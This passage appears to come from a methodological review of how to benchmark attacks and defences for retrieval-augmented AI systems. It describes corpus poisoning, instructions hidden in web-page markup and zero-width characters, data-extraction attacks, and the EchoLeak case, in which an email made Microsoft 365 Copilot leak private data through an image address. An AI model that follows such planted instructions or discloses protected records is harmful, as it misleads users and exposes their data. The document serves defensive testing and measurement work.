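Certified accuracy is a guaranteed minimum accuracy against any attacker within the budget, while an adaptive attack test can reveal failures on queries without a certificate. Evaluating RobustRAG requires both because most of the RealtimeQA queries had no certificate.

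### What to report for each defence

| Report | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Positive rates for all four matched conditions | Counting a worse clean result as protection |
| P, J, N and H, with intervals | Hiding failures that the defence introduced |
| Correct, wrong, refused and uncertain answers, with and without an attack | Rewarding a system for refusing or being vague |
| Accuracy with no documents | Crediting the defence for what the model already knew |
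| Results for one attack passage, an intermediate number and *k* | Choosing a defence that works at only one budget |
| How the threshold was set, and the false-positive rate on separate clean queries | Tuning a detector to the test |
| The adaptive attacker's knowledge, permitted changes and attempts, and the share of passages that evaded the defence | Mistaking a failed adaptation for a strong defence |
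| The highest ASR from any tested attack, with and without the defence | Comparing the systems on an attack that suits only one of them |
| For a certificate, its budget, assumptions, and certified and clean accuracy | Applying the guarantee where it doesn't hold |
| Model calls and added delay per query | Recommending a defence that the operator cannot afford to run |

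## Testing for hidden instructions and data extraction

A false-answer attack succeeds when the system asserts the attacker's claim. Checking only for that claim would miss a reply that gives the library's correct closing time but also follows an instruction hidden in the council's web page. It would also miss an accurate reply that quotes a file the user has no right to see. A tester therefore needs different records and scores for hidden-instruction and data-extraction attacks.

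| | Hidden instruction | Data extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Who sends the query | An ordinary user | The attacker |
| What the attacker plants | A document containing an instruction | Nothing |
| What the record must specify | The user's task, the unwanted action and how to recognise it | The protected content, who may see it and how many queries the attacker gets |
| When the attack succeeds | The system takes the unwanted action | Protected content reaches someone who may not see it |
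| What else to score | Whether the user's task was completed | Whether legitimate users still get useful answers |

### Pairing a task with an unwanted action

Suppose a resident asks Ellenford council's assistant for the library's opening hours, and the page with the hours contains a hidden instruction to add a link to an outside website. Adding the link is the unwanted action. This action should be harmless, easy for software to detect, and something the system wouldn't do otherwise. The tester also needs a copy of the page without the instruction, to confirm that the instruction caused the action.

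Each answer then falls into one of four groups:

| | No link | Link added |
|---|---|---|
| Hours given | Safe and useful | The attack worked, and the resident may not notice |
| Hours not given | Safe but useless | The attack worked and replaced the answer |

Separate rates for the hours and the link don't show how often the two appear together. If 70 of 100 answers give the hours and 30 contain the link, the resident might get a correct answer without the link 70 times. But if all 30 links appear in answers that also give the hours, only 40 answers are correct and free of the link. A benchmark should report how many answers contain both, only the hours, only the link, and neither.

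Paired scoring goes back to BIPIA, the benchmark introduced in *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023). Its two goals for a defence were to lower the attack success rate (ASR) and to preserve performance on regular tasks. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) describes BIPIA as covering summarisation and questions about emails, web pages, tables and code. More capable models had higher ASRs, but that finding is about models from 2023.

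Later papers that use BIPIA don't all define a successful attack the same way. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) counts any influence from the planted instruction as a success and tells its judge to lean towards success when unsure. *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection* (2025) has GPT-3.5-Turbo decide whether the response deviates from the intended one. Their ASRs are therefore not comparable, even on the same items.

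The first of these papers also scores responses from 0 to 3 on the user's task, but a response that acknowledges the planted instruction gets only 1. A model that answers correctly and warns the user about the instruction could therefore lose two-thirds of its task score. Labelling warnings separately would avoid this.

### Whether the malicious document has to be retrieved

Some tests put the malicious document straight into the prompt, and others require the retriever to find it first.

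| Test | Where the malicious text enters | What it mostly contains | What the test counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | The prompt | Instructions | Responses that a judge considers affected |
| Rag 'n Roll | The knowledge base, so it must be retrieved | A false answer | Responses containing the false answer |
| OpenRAG-Soc | The knowledge base, so it must be retrieved | Instructions | Responses that follow the instruction |
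| MPIB | The prompt | Distorted medical evidence | Responses above a level of clinical harm |
| nokast-secureRAG | A detector, with no retriever or generator | Instructions and false claims of authority | Attacks that the detector misses |

De Stefano, Schönherr and Pellegrino (2024) call the attacks in *Rag 'n Roll* indirect prompt injection, but their documents supply false answers rather than instructions to the model. Their results still matter for instruction tests because they show what can happen to a document before it reaches the generator.

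One paper compared placing the text meant to get a document retrieved at the start of the document with placing it directly before the false answer. When this text was a copy of the query, moving it next to the false answer raised the share of purely malicious responses from 23.5% to 38.7%. If the text is at the start of the document, the splitter can separate it from the false answer. According to the paper, the better position typically doubles the malicious share, but this happened with only one of the five attack variants. A hidden instruction can be separated in the same way, and a test that starts at the prompt, after splitting, would miss this.

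### Instructions hidden in web pages

*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) presents OpenRAG-Soc, which tests the whole path from web page to answer. It has 6,200 social-media-style pages, each with a matching control page, and five ways of carrying an instruction: hidden spans and off-screen text, which are in the page's code but which a browser doesn't show; alt text, which describes images; ARIA labels, which help screen readers; and zero-width characters, which are invisible and placed within text.

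The system retrieves five passages by default. Sanitisation removes hidden parts of the page, and normalisation removes invisible or deceptive characters. The last column gives results with an added rule that every sentence in the answer must cite a source. The figures are attack success rates (ASRs).

| Carrier | No defence | Sanitisation | Normalisation | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden spans | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
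| Off-screen text | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Alt text | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| ARIA labels | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Average | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

Each clean-up method works on some carriers and does nothing for others, which an average over carriers would hide. Neither method reduced the ASR for ARIA labels, but it was already low. The ASR covers all queries, so it doesn't show whether the parser dropped the labels, the retriever missed the pages, or the model ignored the instructions. Counting the attacks that reached each component would show where they failed. Cleaning up hidden markup also doesn't remove instructions in the visible body text, which made up 49% of the attacks that got past the defences.

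The 4.7% ASR remaining after all the defences is uncertain because the software that judged whether each response had followed the instruction made errors. In a human audit, it had wrongly flagged 43 of the 840 responses that had not followed the instruction (5.1%). At that error rate, a system that never followed an instruction would still have a measured ASR of about 5%. Most of the wrongly flagged responses were cautious remarks about the content and the rest contained only citations, and the defences may well produce more of both kinds.

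However, when people labelled a sample of the final results, the average ASR changed by no more than 0.8 points. The large drop from 24.9% is therefore probably real, though the exact remaining rate is unclear. Guo and Wei give the audit's size as 1,200 responses, but the counts they report add up to 1,400.

Sanitisation and normalisation together reduced the share of questions the system could answer by about two percentage points. This is a small loss for the protection gained, at least on the pages tested. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenRAG-Soc has no public dataset, so other teams may find it hard to check these results.

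### Following an instruction and causing harm

Adding an unwanted link is less serious than recommending a dangerous dose, but an ASR counts both as one success. *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026), a medical benchmark, therefore grades each response from 0 (safe) to 4 (catastrophic). Its ASR is the share of attacks that lead to a grade of 2 or more, and its severe-harm rate is the share that lead to 3 or more.

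MPIB has 9,697 items, but only 582 contain an attack in a document. Most of the others are ordinary or borderline medical questions, and 644 contain an attack in the user's query. The document attacks mostly exaggerate evidence, hide warnings, change doses or invent citations. They therefore resemble poisoning more than hidden instructions, and MPIB has no separate label for whether the model followed such instructions. The results below are for the 64 document attacks in the test set, without a defence.

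| Model | ASR (grade 2 or more) | Severe harm (grade 3 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 53.1% | 7.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 59.4% | 37.5% |
| MMed-Llama-3-8B | 92.2% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.6% | 0.0% |

Qwen and Llama have similar ASRs, but Llama's severe-harm rate is almost five times Qwen's. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Lee and colleagues added in July 2026, had no severe cases, but with 64 attacks, the 95% Wilson interval for a rate of zero still extends to 5.7%.

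Those two models also refused about 80% of the time. If the refusal rate covers the same 64 items, the judge must have labelled at least 14 of GPT-5.5's responses as both refusals and moderately harmful. An operator would need to read those responses to tell whether the harm came from the planted text or from withholding medical advice.

Errors in the judge's output affect the results even more. Lee and colleagues count a verdict as unsafe if their software can't parse it, which gives MMed-Llama-3-8B 41 severe cases out of 64. An alternative table in their appendix gives a rate equal to 14 out of 64. The 27 extra cases appear to be entirely unreadable verdicts, so the model's severe-harm rate could be anywhere from 22% to 64%.

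### Legitimate instructions in documents

Manuals, recipes and safety notices are full of instructions, so a defence that removes every command would also damage ordinary documents. Guo and Wei therefore include pages with harmless commands. Rai tests the distinction between harmless and suspicious commands more directly by putting the same sentence into two contexts. For example, a sentence about deleting earlier output is harmless in a disk-utility manual but suspicious in a news story.

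Rai's detector, nokast-secureRAG, reads the query and the retrieved text together before they reach the generator. It labelled both halves correctly in 75% of 120 such pairs. Prompt-Guard-86M, a public detector, did so in only 9%. In the main test, Prompt-Guard-86M caught 90% of the attacks but also flagged 69% of the harmless texts, so its detection rate alone is misleading.

The pairs don't prove that Rai's detector uses the query, because the surrounding text within each pair differs too. Another public detector, which reads only the retrieved text, got both halves right in 54% of the pairs. A stricter test would keep the document fixed and change only the query.

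Rai also reports an "ASR" of 0.6%, but this is the share of malicious texts that the detector missed. No generator processed those texts, so it is unknown how many would have changed an answer. The detector caught only 2 of 300 PoisonedRAG passages, which contain false facts but no instructions. A good score on hidden instructions therefore doesn't show that a defence can stop false-answer attacks.

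MPIB also measures how defences affect responses to ordinary questions. Its combined defence reduced Meditron-70B's severe-harm rate on document attacks from 53.1% to 37.5%, but raised the model's refusal rate on ordinary medical questions from 16.0% to 33.6%.

### Three goals of data extraction

Extraction attacks can have three goals, and each needs its own score.

In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to learn only whether a document is in the knowledge base. Learning that a person has a record at an addiction clinic is harmful even if the system reveals nothing from the record. Xu and colleagues describe one method, in which the attacker asks questions whose answers depend on whether the document is present. To test for this, the tester can take 100 similar records, remove half of them at random from the knowledge base, and have the attacker say which ones remain. The removal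 should be random because otherwise the attacker might tell the two groups apart by topic or date. If the attacker correctly identifies 40 of the 50 remaining records but also wrongly names 10 of the 50 removed ones, the benchmark should report both figures.

One test measures whether an attacker can recover a chosen record, such as one employee's file. The tester lists the protected facts beforehand and reports how many the attacker recovers within the query limit. Facts that are easy to guess, such as a common blood type, make poor targets.

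An attacker trying to recover the corpus wants as many records as possible and doesn't know what they contain. The tester has to count distinct records, because many successful queries may reveal the same few.

### Leak rate and corpus coverage

Suppose an attacker sends 100 queries to a system with 1,000 protected records. Thirty answers leak protected text, but together they expose only 12 distinct records.

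leak rate = queries that leak / all queries = 30 / 100 = 30%

corpus coverage = distinct records exposed / all protected records = 12 / 1,000 = 1.2%

The leak rate measures how often the system fails when attacked, and coverage measures how much of the collection the attacker has obtained. Neither measures whether a particular record the attacker wanted was among the 12 leaked. The number of leaked records is also worth reporting, because leaking 12 records from a collection of a million would give a coverage of only 0.0012% but harm just as many people.

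*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) uses other measures, which can give very different results for the same attack. Suppose each of the 100 queries in the example retrieves five records, making 500 in total including repeats. These include 60 distinct records, and 80 of the 100 answers contain some information.

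| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Their ASR: informative answers with a protected record retrieved | 80 / 100 | 80% |
| Leak rate | 30 / 100 | 30% |
| Their retrieval score: distinct protected records retrieved, as a share of all retrievals | 60 / 500 | 12% |
| Their combined score: distinct protected records retrieved and reproduced, as a share of all retrievals | 12 / 500 | 2.4% |
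| Corpus coverage | 12 / 1,000 | 1.2% |

Their ASR counts an ordinary, helpful answer as a successful attack if the retriever returned a protected record, even if the answer leaks nothing. Their retrieval score measures how rarely the attacker's queries retrieve the same records, which is a poor measure of how much of the collection is at risk. If 200 queries each retrieved five new records, the score would be 100% regardless of the collection's size. Those 1,000 records would be about 77% of the benchmark's Pokémon collection but less than 1% of its medical one.

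### What the extraction benchmark found

Qi and colleagues tested six attacks and four defences on medical conversations, company emails, Harry Potter text and Pokémon articles. The attacks differ in how they target text for retrieval. All except IKEA also include an instruction for the generator to copy out the retrieved text. The table gives the retrieval score, averaged over the four collections. The threshold defence discards records that aren't similar enough to the query.

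| Attack | How it chooses queries | No defence | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| RandText | Random sentences from a language model | 11.7% | 6.0% |
| RandToken | Random word fragments | 20.3% | 11.2% |
| RandEmb | Text tuned to match vectors sampled from Wikipedia | 56.9% | 28.7% |
| DGEA | Text tuned to be unlike anything already extracted | 60.9% | 24.0% |
| CopyBreak | New subjects, alternating with continuations of extracted text | 26.5% | 22.4% |
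| IKEA | Natural questions on topics that worked before | 24.5% | 31.3% |

IKEA's score rises under the threshold, although the defence can only remove records from a retrieved list. This is probably because the threshold also reduces the number of retrievals, which is the score's denominator. In the example above, if the threshold cut the retrievals from 500 to 250 and the distinct records from 60 to 40, the score would rise from 12% to 16%. IKEA also adapts its questions to earlier answers, so it may have found other records. Reporting the number of distinct records would show which explanation is right.

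Three embedding models served as retrievers. DGEA worked well only when the attacker used the same embedding model as the system, while IKEA and CopyBreak worked about as well with a different model as with the same one. A benchmark that tests only matching models would therefore overrate DGEA.

The generators were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The GPT models copied more of the retrieved text when told to, which Qi and colleagues attribute to better instruction-following. All four models are now old, and the open ones were probably much smaller than the GPT models, so the result isn't good evidence that open models are safer.

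None of the four defences stopped every attack. A language model that screens incoming queries blocked most attacks, but not IKEA, because its questions look innocent. A system prompt forbidding the release of private text also worked less well against IKEA. Telling the generator to summarise reduced copying under every attack. On a Vietnamese medical collection, for example, it cut RandToken's word-overlap score from 100% to about 4%.

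A summary can reveal a diagnosis without repeating a sentence, so low word overlap doesn't mean the information is safe. IKEA's overlap on the same collection was below 2% because the attack gets the system to paraphrase. For private facts, a tester should check whether each protected fact appears in the answer in any wording. Overlap is a better measure for copyrighted text, where exact wording matters.

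### Controls for an extraction test

The first control is to plant invented records, often called canaries, that look genuine but contain unique details. For example, a canary might describe a fictional patient with a random reference number and an unusual combination of symptoms. If the number appears in an answer, the text almost certainly came from the knowledge base. The symptoms help detect a leak that the generator has paraphrased. Guo and Wei tag the OpenRAG-Soc pages that contain a canary but report no leak rate for them.

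Markers are less useful for estimating low coverage. With 50 markers and a true coverage of 1.2%, the expected number exposed is 0.6, and the chance of seeing none is about 55%. A tester who owns the collection should therefore compare the answers with all the protected records and use the markers as a check.

The second control is to send the same queries to the generator without retrieval. This matters for public test data such as the Harry Potter books, which a model may have memorized in training. De Stefano and colleagues saw signs of the same problem with Natural Questions, where every model they tested except GPT-4 did better on the original questions than on reworded ones. Qi and colleagues count a success only if the retriever returns a protected record, but the generator could still have produced the text from memory. The tester can also remove a single chosen record and repeat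 the query, which keeps the rest of the system the same.

The third control is a set of access rules, which the tester needs to decide what counts as a leak. Xu and colleagues define disclosure as releasing or reconstructing protected content beyond what a policy permits. For example, a payroll assistant might be allowed to tell an employee their own salary but not a colleague's, and to tell a manager a team's average salary. The tester should label each record with who may see it and in what form, and each query with who is asking. The tester should also combine answers given to the same user, because two permitted averages can reveal one person's salary if the teams differ by only that person.

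Finally, the tester needs benign queries to measure how much a defence reduces the system's usefulness. Qi and colleagues found that raising the similarity threshold to 0.5 or above brought nearly every attack's retrieval score close to zero, but the system also failed to retrieve many of the records that legitimate users needed. The benign set should include requests that resemble attacks, such as an employee asking for the exact wording of a contract clause. A query screen might reject this request, and a summarising defence might return a paraphrase that the employee can't use.

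## Checking whether scores carry over to other systems

An attack success rate (ASR) describes one system, one document collection and one set of attack texts. Operators usually run a different system, so a published score may not apply to theirs. The most direct evidence on whether scores carry over comes from researchers who tried to repeat earlier results.

### Why repeated tests gave lower scores

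Zhang and colleagues used PoisonedRAG's original code but got an ASR of 62% on NQ, compared with the 97% first reported. Poorly written false accounts probably explain much of the gap, since the ASR rose to 84% when GPT-4.1 wrote the accounts. The remaining 13 points could come from the generator, the choice of questions or the scoring method. No run separates these factors, and nobody can repeat the original test exactly because it used PaLM 2, which Google has withdrawn.

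PoisonedRAG's code calls a language model to write its attack texts, so running the code with another model produces a different attack. Later testers therefore need a paper's attack texts as well as its code.

Changing the generator can also change which version of an attack looks stronger. With GPT-4 as generator, the white-box version of PoisonedRAG did 8 to 17 points worse than the black-box version, depending on which model wrote the drafts. With the other three generators, the two versions were never more than three points apart.

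BadRAG and Phantom failed because of the similarity measure. Using the dot product restored their high scores on NQ, HotpotQA and MS MARCO. Phantom's ASR was 97% on both HotpotQA and MS MARCO, while BadRAG's was 77% on HotpotQA and 72% on MS MARCO. But on the medium expansion of NQ, which adds five correct texts per query, both attacks fell to 1% or less even with the dot product. The original results were therefore repeatable, but they depended on using the dot product and on not having the added correct texts, and an operator's system may differ in either respect.

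A tester repeating an attack should start with the published passages and original settings, then change one thing at a time. If the original model is no longer available, the first run can't reproduce the old score, but it gives a baseline for measuring later changes.

### Six other retrieval frameworks

Zhang and colleagues also ran RSB's attacks on six more elaborate systems. The table shows three of the attacks on the original NQ collection.

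| System | Difference from plain RAG | PoisonedRAG (black-box) | CorruptRAG-AK | JamInject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | – | 62% | 88% | 85% |
| AAR | Uses a specially trained retriever | 66% | 89% | 87% |
| SuRe | Drafts several answers and summarises the evidence for each | 48% | 63% | 47% |
| Adaptive-RAG | A classifier decides whether to retrieve | 55% | 83% | 85% |
| IRCoT | Keeps retrieving until it finds an answer | 60% | 87% | 85% |
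| FLARE | Answers first, and retrieves only if the model gives that answer a low probability | 11% | 12% | 2% |
| RQRAG | Decides whether to retrieve, then splits and clarifies the query | 70% | 73% | 2% |

The attacks transferred well to most of these systems. Zhang and colleagues cite FLARE as an example of how optional retrieval can protect a system. But Adaptive-RAG, which also makes retrieval optional, did little better than plain RAG, presumably because its classifier sent most questions to the retriever.

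Like TrustRAG, FLARE probably answered mostly from memory and seldom used the documents. Its accuracy stayed between 64% and 68% under all seven targeted attacks. On the large expansion of NQ, with 30 correct texts added per query, its accuracy rose only to between 75% and 78%, although plain RAG answered 98% of the same questions correctly without an attack.

Optional retrieval can lower the measured ASR without making the generator more resistant to attack. Suppose a system retrieves documents for 20% of queries, and the attack succeeds on 60% of those. Its ASR is 0.20 × 0.60 = 12%. A system that uses the same generator but always retrieves would have an ASR of 60%. A benchmark should therefore report how often the system retrieved anything, how often an attack passage reached the generator, and how often the attack then succeeded. RSB reports none of these rates for the six frameworks.

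RQRAG's 2% for JamInject should be read with the same caution, since only 59% of its answers were correct under that attack, compared with 96% on the large expansion. A likely explanation is that the attack passages crowded out the evidence and the system guessed instead of refusing. The attack rarely caused the refusals it was designed to produce, but users still got many wrong answers.

### Conversations, images and agents

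People in a conversation often ask questions that depend on earlier turns, such as "When did she leave?" Many systems rewrite these questions to stand alone before searching. To test this setup, Zhang and colleagues had a language model build a five-turn conversation around each target query, whose last turn asked for the same information in different words. The system rewrote the last turn for retrieval, then gave the generator the conversation, the retrieved passages and the user's original wording.

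| Attack, with GPT-4o-mini as generator | ASR, single question | ASR, conversation | Retrieval F1, single question | Retrieval F1, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG (black-box) | 62% | 44% | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 88% | 48% | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Injected instruction | 94% | 17% | 0.91 | 0.52 |

PoisonedRAG's ASR and its retrieval score both fell by about 30%, so most of its loss may come from the retriever missing passages that copy the original question. The injected instruction's ASR fell much more than its retrieval score did. The instruction specifies the answer to one particular question, and the user no longer asks that question in the same words. An attacker who wrote passages for a range of wordings might recover much of the loss, so these results don't show that conversations are safer.

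The conversation test also needed a clean run, as the results for the trigger-based attacks show. The retriever returned none of these attacks' passages, but the reported ASRs still ranged from 20% to 73%, so the attack passages cannot have caused the refusals counted there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had some of the highest ASRs, at 69% to 73%, possibly just because it declines to answer when the evidence is poor.

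For images, RSB used 50 queries from InfoSeek, a dataset of questions about pictures, with a knowledge base of 481,782 image–text pairs. Adapted black-box PoisonedRAG had an ASR of 66% to 85% across six models, and JamInject reached at least 95% on all of them. In every case, the attacker planted the same image that the user would later submit and changed only the text paired with it. This might be realistic for a famous landmark or a product photo, but not for a picture the user has just taken. The test also doesn't cover attacks that alter the image.

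The agent test gave the attacker an even greater advantage. The agent solved multi-step questions by looking up past examples in a memory of 10,000 entries, each stored under a vector. In the adapted poisoning attacks, the attacker stored the malicious entry under the target query's own vector, which makes retrieval almost certain. Someone who can only submit text to an agent couldn't do this directly.

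Results varied widely between models. AgentPoison succeeded on 83% of queries with GPT-4o and 4% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Adapted PoisonedRAG reached 47% with Claude but only 25% with GPT-4o. Even so, only 18% of GPT-4o's answers under adapted PoisonedRAG were correct, and more than half were neither correct nor what the attacker wanted.

### Four architectures with the same model

RSB's frameworks differ in too many ways to show which design choice matters. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, kept the language model fixed and compared four designs, using GPT-5-mini throughout:

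- Plain RAG retrieves ten passages and answers once.
- The agent decides when to search, and can reword its query or open a document for closer reading.
- MADAM-RAG gives each of ten passages to a separate copy of the model. The copies debate, and another call to the model writes the final answer.
- The recursive language model (RLM) receives every passage from each Wikipedia article that appears in the top 100 results, typically about 2,600 passages. It writes code to search them and calls itself on smaller parts.

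Korn used 921 NQ questions for which the retriever already found a golden passage in the top ten. The attacker planted one passage per question, which was an ordinary false passage in one condition and a CorruptRAG-AK passage in the other. CorruptRAG-AK passages present the correct answer as outdated. Both passages supported the same wrong answer. The paper's description of the selection doesn't quite match the total of 921, since removing 229 ambiguous questions from about 1,070 would leave about 841.

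| System | Accuracy without attack | ASR, ordinary false passage | ASR, CorruptRAG-AK | Judged incorrect, CorruptRAG-AK | Hedged, CorruptRAG-AK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 92.0% | 32.8% | 83.0% | 72.5% | 10.9% |
| Agent | 92.4% | 11.4% | 45.9% | 29.3% | 18.2% |
| MADAM-RAG | 56.6% | 34.2% | 51.9% | 1.5% | 52.2% |
| RLM | 91.5% | 18.7% | 27.0% | 29.2% | 1.5% |

Korn's main finding is the gap between plain RAG and the RLM. Among the questions that each system answered correctly without an attack, CorruptRAG-AK succeeded on 81.9% with plain RAG and 24.4% with the RLM. Attack success rates differed by almost 58 points across the three systems, even though their clean accuracy was similar.

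The last two columns complicate the ranking. MADAM-RAG had 478 successful attacks by Korn's count, but the judge classed only 14 of its answers as incorrect. Nearly all of the rest must therefore have been non-answers or hedged answers, which give both the correct and the false claim without choosing, although the paper says that an attack counts only if it fools the system. If only incorrect answers count, MADAM-RAG has the lowest rate by far, and the agent and the RLM are level. Plain RAG is worst by either count. MADAM-RAG is still a poor choice in this form, since it failed to give a definite answer to 41.4% of questions even without an attack. This may be partly because Korn's version differs from the original design.

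Korn also asked why CorruptRAG-AK did better than the ordinary false passage. The content effect is the difference in ASR on questions where both passages were retrieved in their respective runs, so that only the text differs. The rest of the gap is the retrieval effect:

total gap = content effect + retrieval effect

Most of CorruptRAG-AK's advantage in plain RAG, the agent and the RLM came from its wording, and the rest came from being retrieved more often. Wording accounted for 32.2 of the 50.2 percentage points in plain RAG, 30.2 of 34.5 in the agent, and 8.2 of 8.4 in the RLM. Retrieval added little in the RLM because its huge context already contained the ordinary passage 94.5% of the time, compared with about 61.5% for the other systems. Better retrieval filtering alone would therefore leave much of the problem in these three systems. With MADAM-RAG, the wording made no measurable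 difference.

The reason the RLM resisted so well is less clear. Its code may compare sources carefully, or one false passage may count for little among 2,600. Korn argues against the second explanation because the RLM was more robust even though its context contained the ordinary false passage more often. This isn't convincing, because a passage that is always present can still be heavily outnumbered. The RLM's code also may not have read the passage, since Korn recorded only whether it was in the context. Giving plain RAG the same documents would help settle this, but about 90% of the RLM's contexts were too long for GPT-5-mini to read at once.

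The agent's advantage may also shrink on obscure topics. Every question in the test had a golden passage that could be retrieved, so searching again could turn up more support for the correct answer. The attack texts weren't adapted to any of the four designs, and all the results come from one model and one dataset. Response time also matters to operators. The median answer took 6.4 seconds with plain RAG, 11.0 with the agent and 79.5 with the RLM.

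### Newer models

SafeRAG's generators date from 2023 and 2024, and RSB's newest dates from spring 2025. No published test appears to run either benchmark's attacks on a model released in 2026 with the other settings unchanged, so these benchmarks don't show whether current models resist poisoning better than the older ones.

The closest comparison is between GPT-5-mini, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and the older GPT-4o-mini. In Korn's test of plain RAG with GPT-5-mini, about 92% of answers under CorruptRAG-AK contained the attacker's answer. The original CorruptRAG paper reported 95% with GPT-4o-mini. Both tests used NQ and one attack passage per query. The newer model doesn't look much safer, but Korn retrieved ten passages instead of five and used a more recent model, GPT-5.2, to write the attack texts. Either change could have hidden a real improvement or exaggerated one.

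The medical benchmark MPIB includes a 2026 model, GPT-5.5, but its document attacks target medical advice and are inserted directly into the prompt, so its results can't be compared with RSB's.

A proper comparison would run the old and new models on the same retrieved lists, first with the old attack texts and then with texts rewritten by a current model. It should also include a test of both models on every question without documents, since a newer model may have a lower ASR only because it can answer more NQ questions without retrieval.

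### What the attacker has to manage first

In most poisoning benchmarks, the attacker can plant a passage and knows the exact query, and nobody cleans up the index. Ten of RSB's 13 attacks need the target query. Zhang and colleagues left out an attack that relies on the system citing live web pages, because RSB models a fixed offline collection.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how different a deployed system can be. Copilot answers questions from a user's emails and files. Security researchers at Aim Labs disclosed the flaw in June 2025 and described an attack that began with an ordinary email to the victim, containing instructions worded as if for a human reader. If the victim later asked Copilot about a related subject, the retriever could return the email, and the instructions could make Copilot put private data from its context into the address of an image. The victim's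 browser would request the image automatically, sending the data to the attacker. Microsoft listed the flaw as CVE-2025-32711, fixed it on its own servers and said it knew of no affected customers.

| Condition | Most poisoning benchmarks | EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Getting text into the collection | The tester adds it | Anyone who could email the victim could add it |
| Knowing the query | Exact wording | A guess at likely subjects, with one email able to cover many |
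| Staying indexed | Queries follow straight after planting | The email had to remain until the victim asked a suitable question |
| Success | The answer contains or asserts a false claim | Private data leaves the organisation |

Getting write access was the easiest part of EchoLeak, although assuming it in a benchmark looks generous. Knowing the query was harder, so a test that gives the attacker the exact queries would overestimate the chance that a planted document is retrieved. EchoLeak's attacker planted a document to extract data, which combined two attacks that benchmarks usually test separately. The data escaped through an image request, so a benchmark that scores only the text of the answer could miss the leak.

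The disclosure shows that such an attack was possible, but not how often it would have worked. An operator can roughly estimate that rate by measuring the missing conditions. If 50% of planted documents get past the checks on new content, 40% of those are still indexed when someone asks, and the ASR on realistic queries is 80%, the attack works in 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.80 = 16% of cases. No public benchmark can supply the first two figures, because they depend on the operator's own upload rules and clean-up schedule.

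### Where research is thin

In EchoLeak, the attacker targeted any query that might bring up the email. Xu and colleagues counted the papers that deal with such open-ended targets or with extracting records that the attacker can't name beforehand.

| Main purpose of the paper | Papers | Concerned with open families |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 64 | 31 (48%) |
| Defence | 56 | 2 (4%) |
| Evaluation | 15 | 1 (7%) |

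Attack research therefore extends well beyond what most benchmarks and defences cover. The survey also found 42 attacks that plant content before retrieval but only four defences that mainly protect the knowledge base.

The exact shares depend on how Xu and colleagues chose and classified the papers. A language model screened the search results and found 552 eligible works. Experts selected 132 of these, and the researchers added three more by following up related work. They assigned each paper only one main purpose, so an attack paper that tests unseen queries doesn't count as an evaluation study. Testers may therefore find usable open-family queries in the attack papers. The search ended in April 2026, just before Korn's paper appeared.

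Language and format limit the benchmarks too. SafeRAG is in Chinese and RSB is in English, and they use different attacks, so comparing their scores does not measure the effect of language. Measuring it would require a checked translation of the same questions, evidence and attacks. Tests on tables, scanned documents and audio would need their own attack texts, because the software that extracts the text may drop or alter a planted passage.

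Good scores on public test sets are also harder to trust because developers can tune defences to the published texts, and new models may have been trained on the questions, answers and attacks. Attacks withheld from developers give better evidence, especially if someone else wrote them.

### Keeping a benchmark usable

Each kind of change calls for a different rerun:

| What changed | What to run again | What the tester can keep |
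|---|---|---|
| Generator | All answers, with the old attack texts and with redrafted ones | Retrieved lists, unless the generator also writes the search queries |
| Embedding model, similarity measure or splitter | Retrieval and everything after it, with white-box attacks optimised again | Questions and black-box attack texts |
| Document collection | The check of correct answers, the count of supporting passages, then retrieval and answers | Questions whose answers are still true |
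| Query rewriting or agent design | All runs, with a log of every search | The original index |
| Judge | The scoring of all stored answers, old and new | The answers |

The following routine keeps old and new scores comparable.

1. Give the questions, attack texts, document collection, index settings, generator and judge separate version numbers, and print all six with every score. One number for the whole benchmark would hide which part changed.
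2. Keep one reference system that can always run again, with an open generator stored locally and a frozen copy of the index. Run it each time. If its score moves by more than its usual variation, something in the test software or the scoring has changed.
3. Repeat the clean run with the new system, and check that each correct answer is still correct, since companies replace their chief executives.
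4. Run the old attack texts without changes. The difference from the old score shows how the new system handles the old attack.
5. Let a current model redraft the attack texts under the same rules and number of attempts, then run them on both systems if the old one is still available. A system that does well only in step 4 may have outgrown the old texts without becoming safer.
6. Compare the systems query by query, and read the answers that changed. If the provider has withdrawn the old model, use its stored answers for the old attack and say that it never faced the new one.
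7. Publish a new version instead of correcting an old one in place, and keep the old files. When nearly every system defeats an attack, keep a small sample of it to catch later failures and spend the remaining effort on newer attacks.

Hosted models can change without a new name, so the reference run and a small sample of attacks are worth repeating on a fixed schedule, perhaps monthly. A full rerun can wait until the generator, index or collection changes. The 12 runs in Korn's experiment produced 11,052 answers and cost an estimated $344 in model fees, including the attack texts and the judge, plus about $120 in computing. MADAM-RAG took 259 of the experiment's 359 hours, so a team with little time could test the slowest designs on fewer questions.
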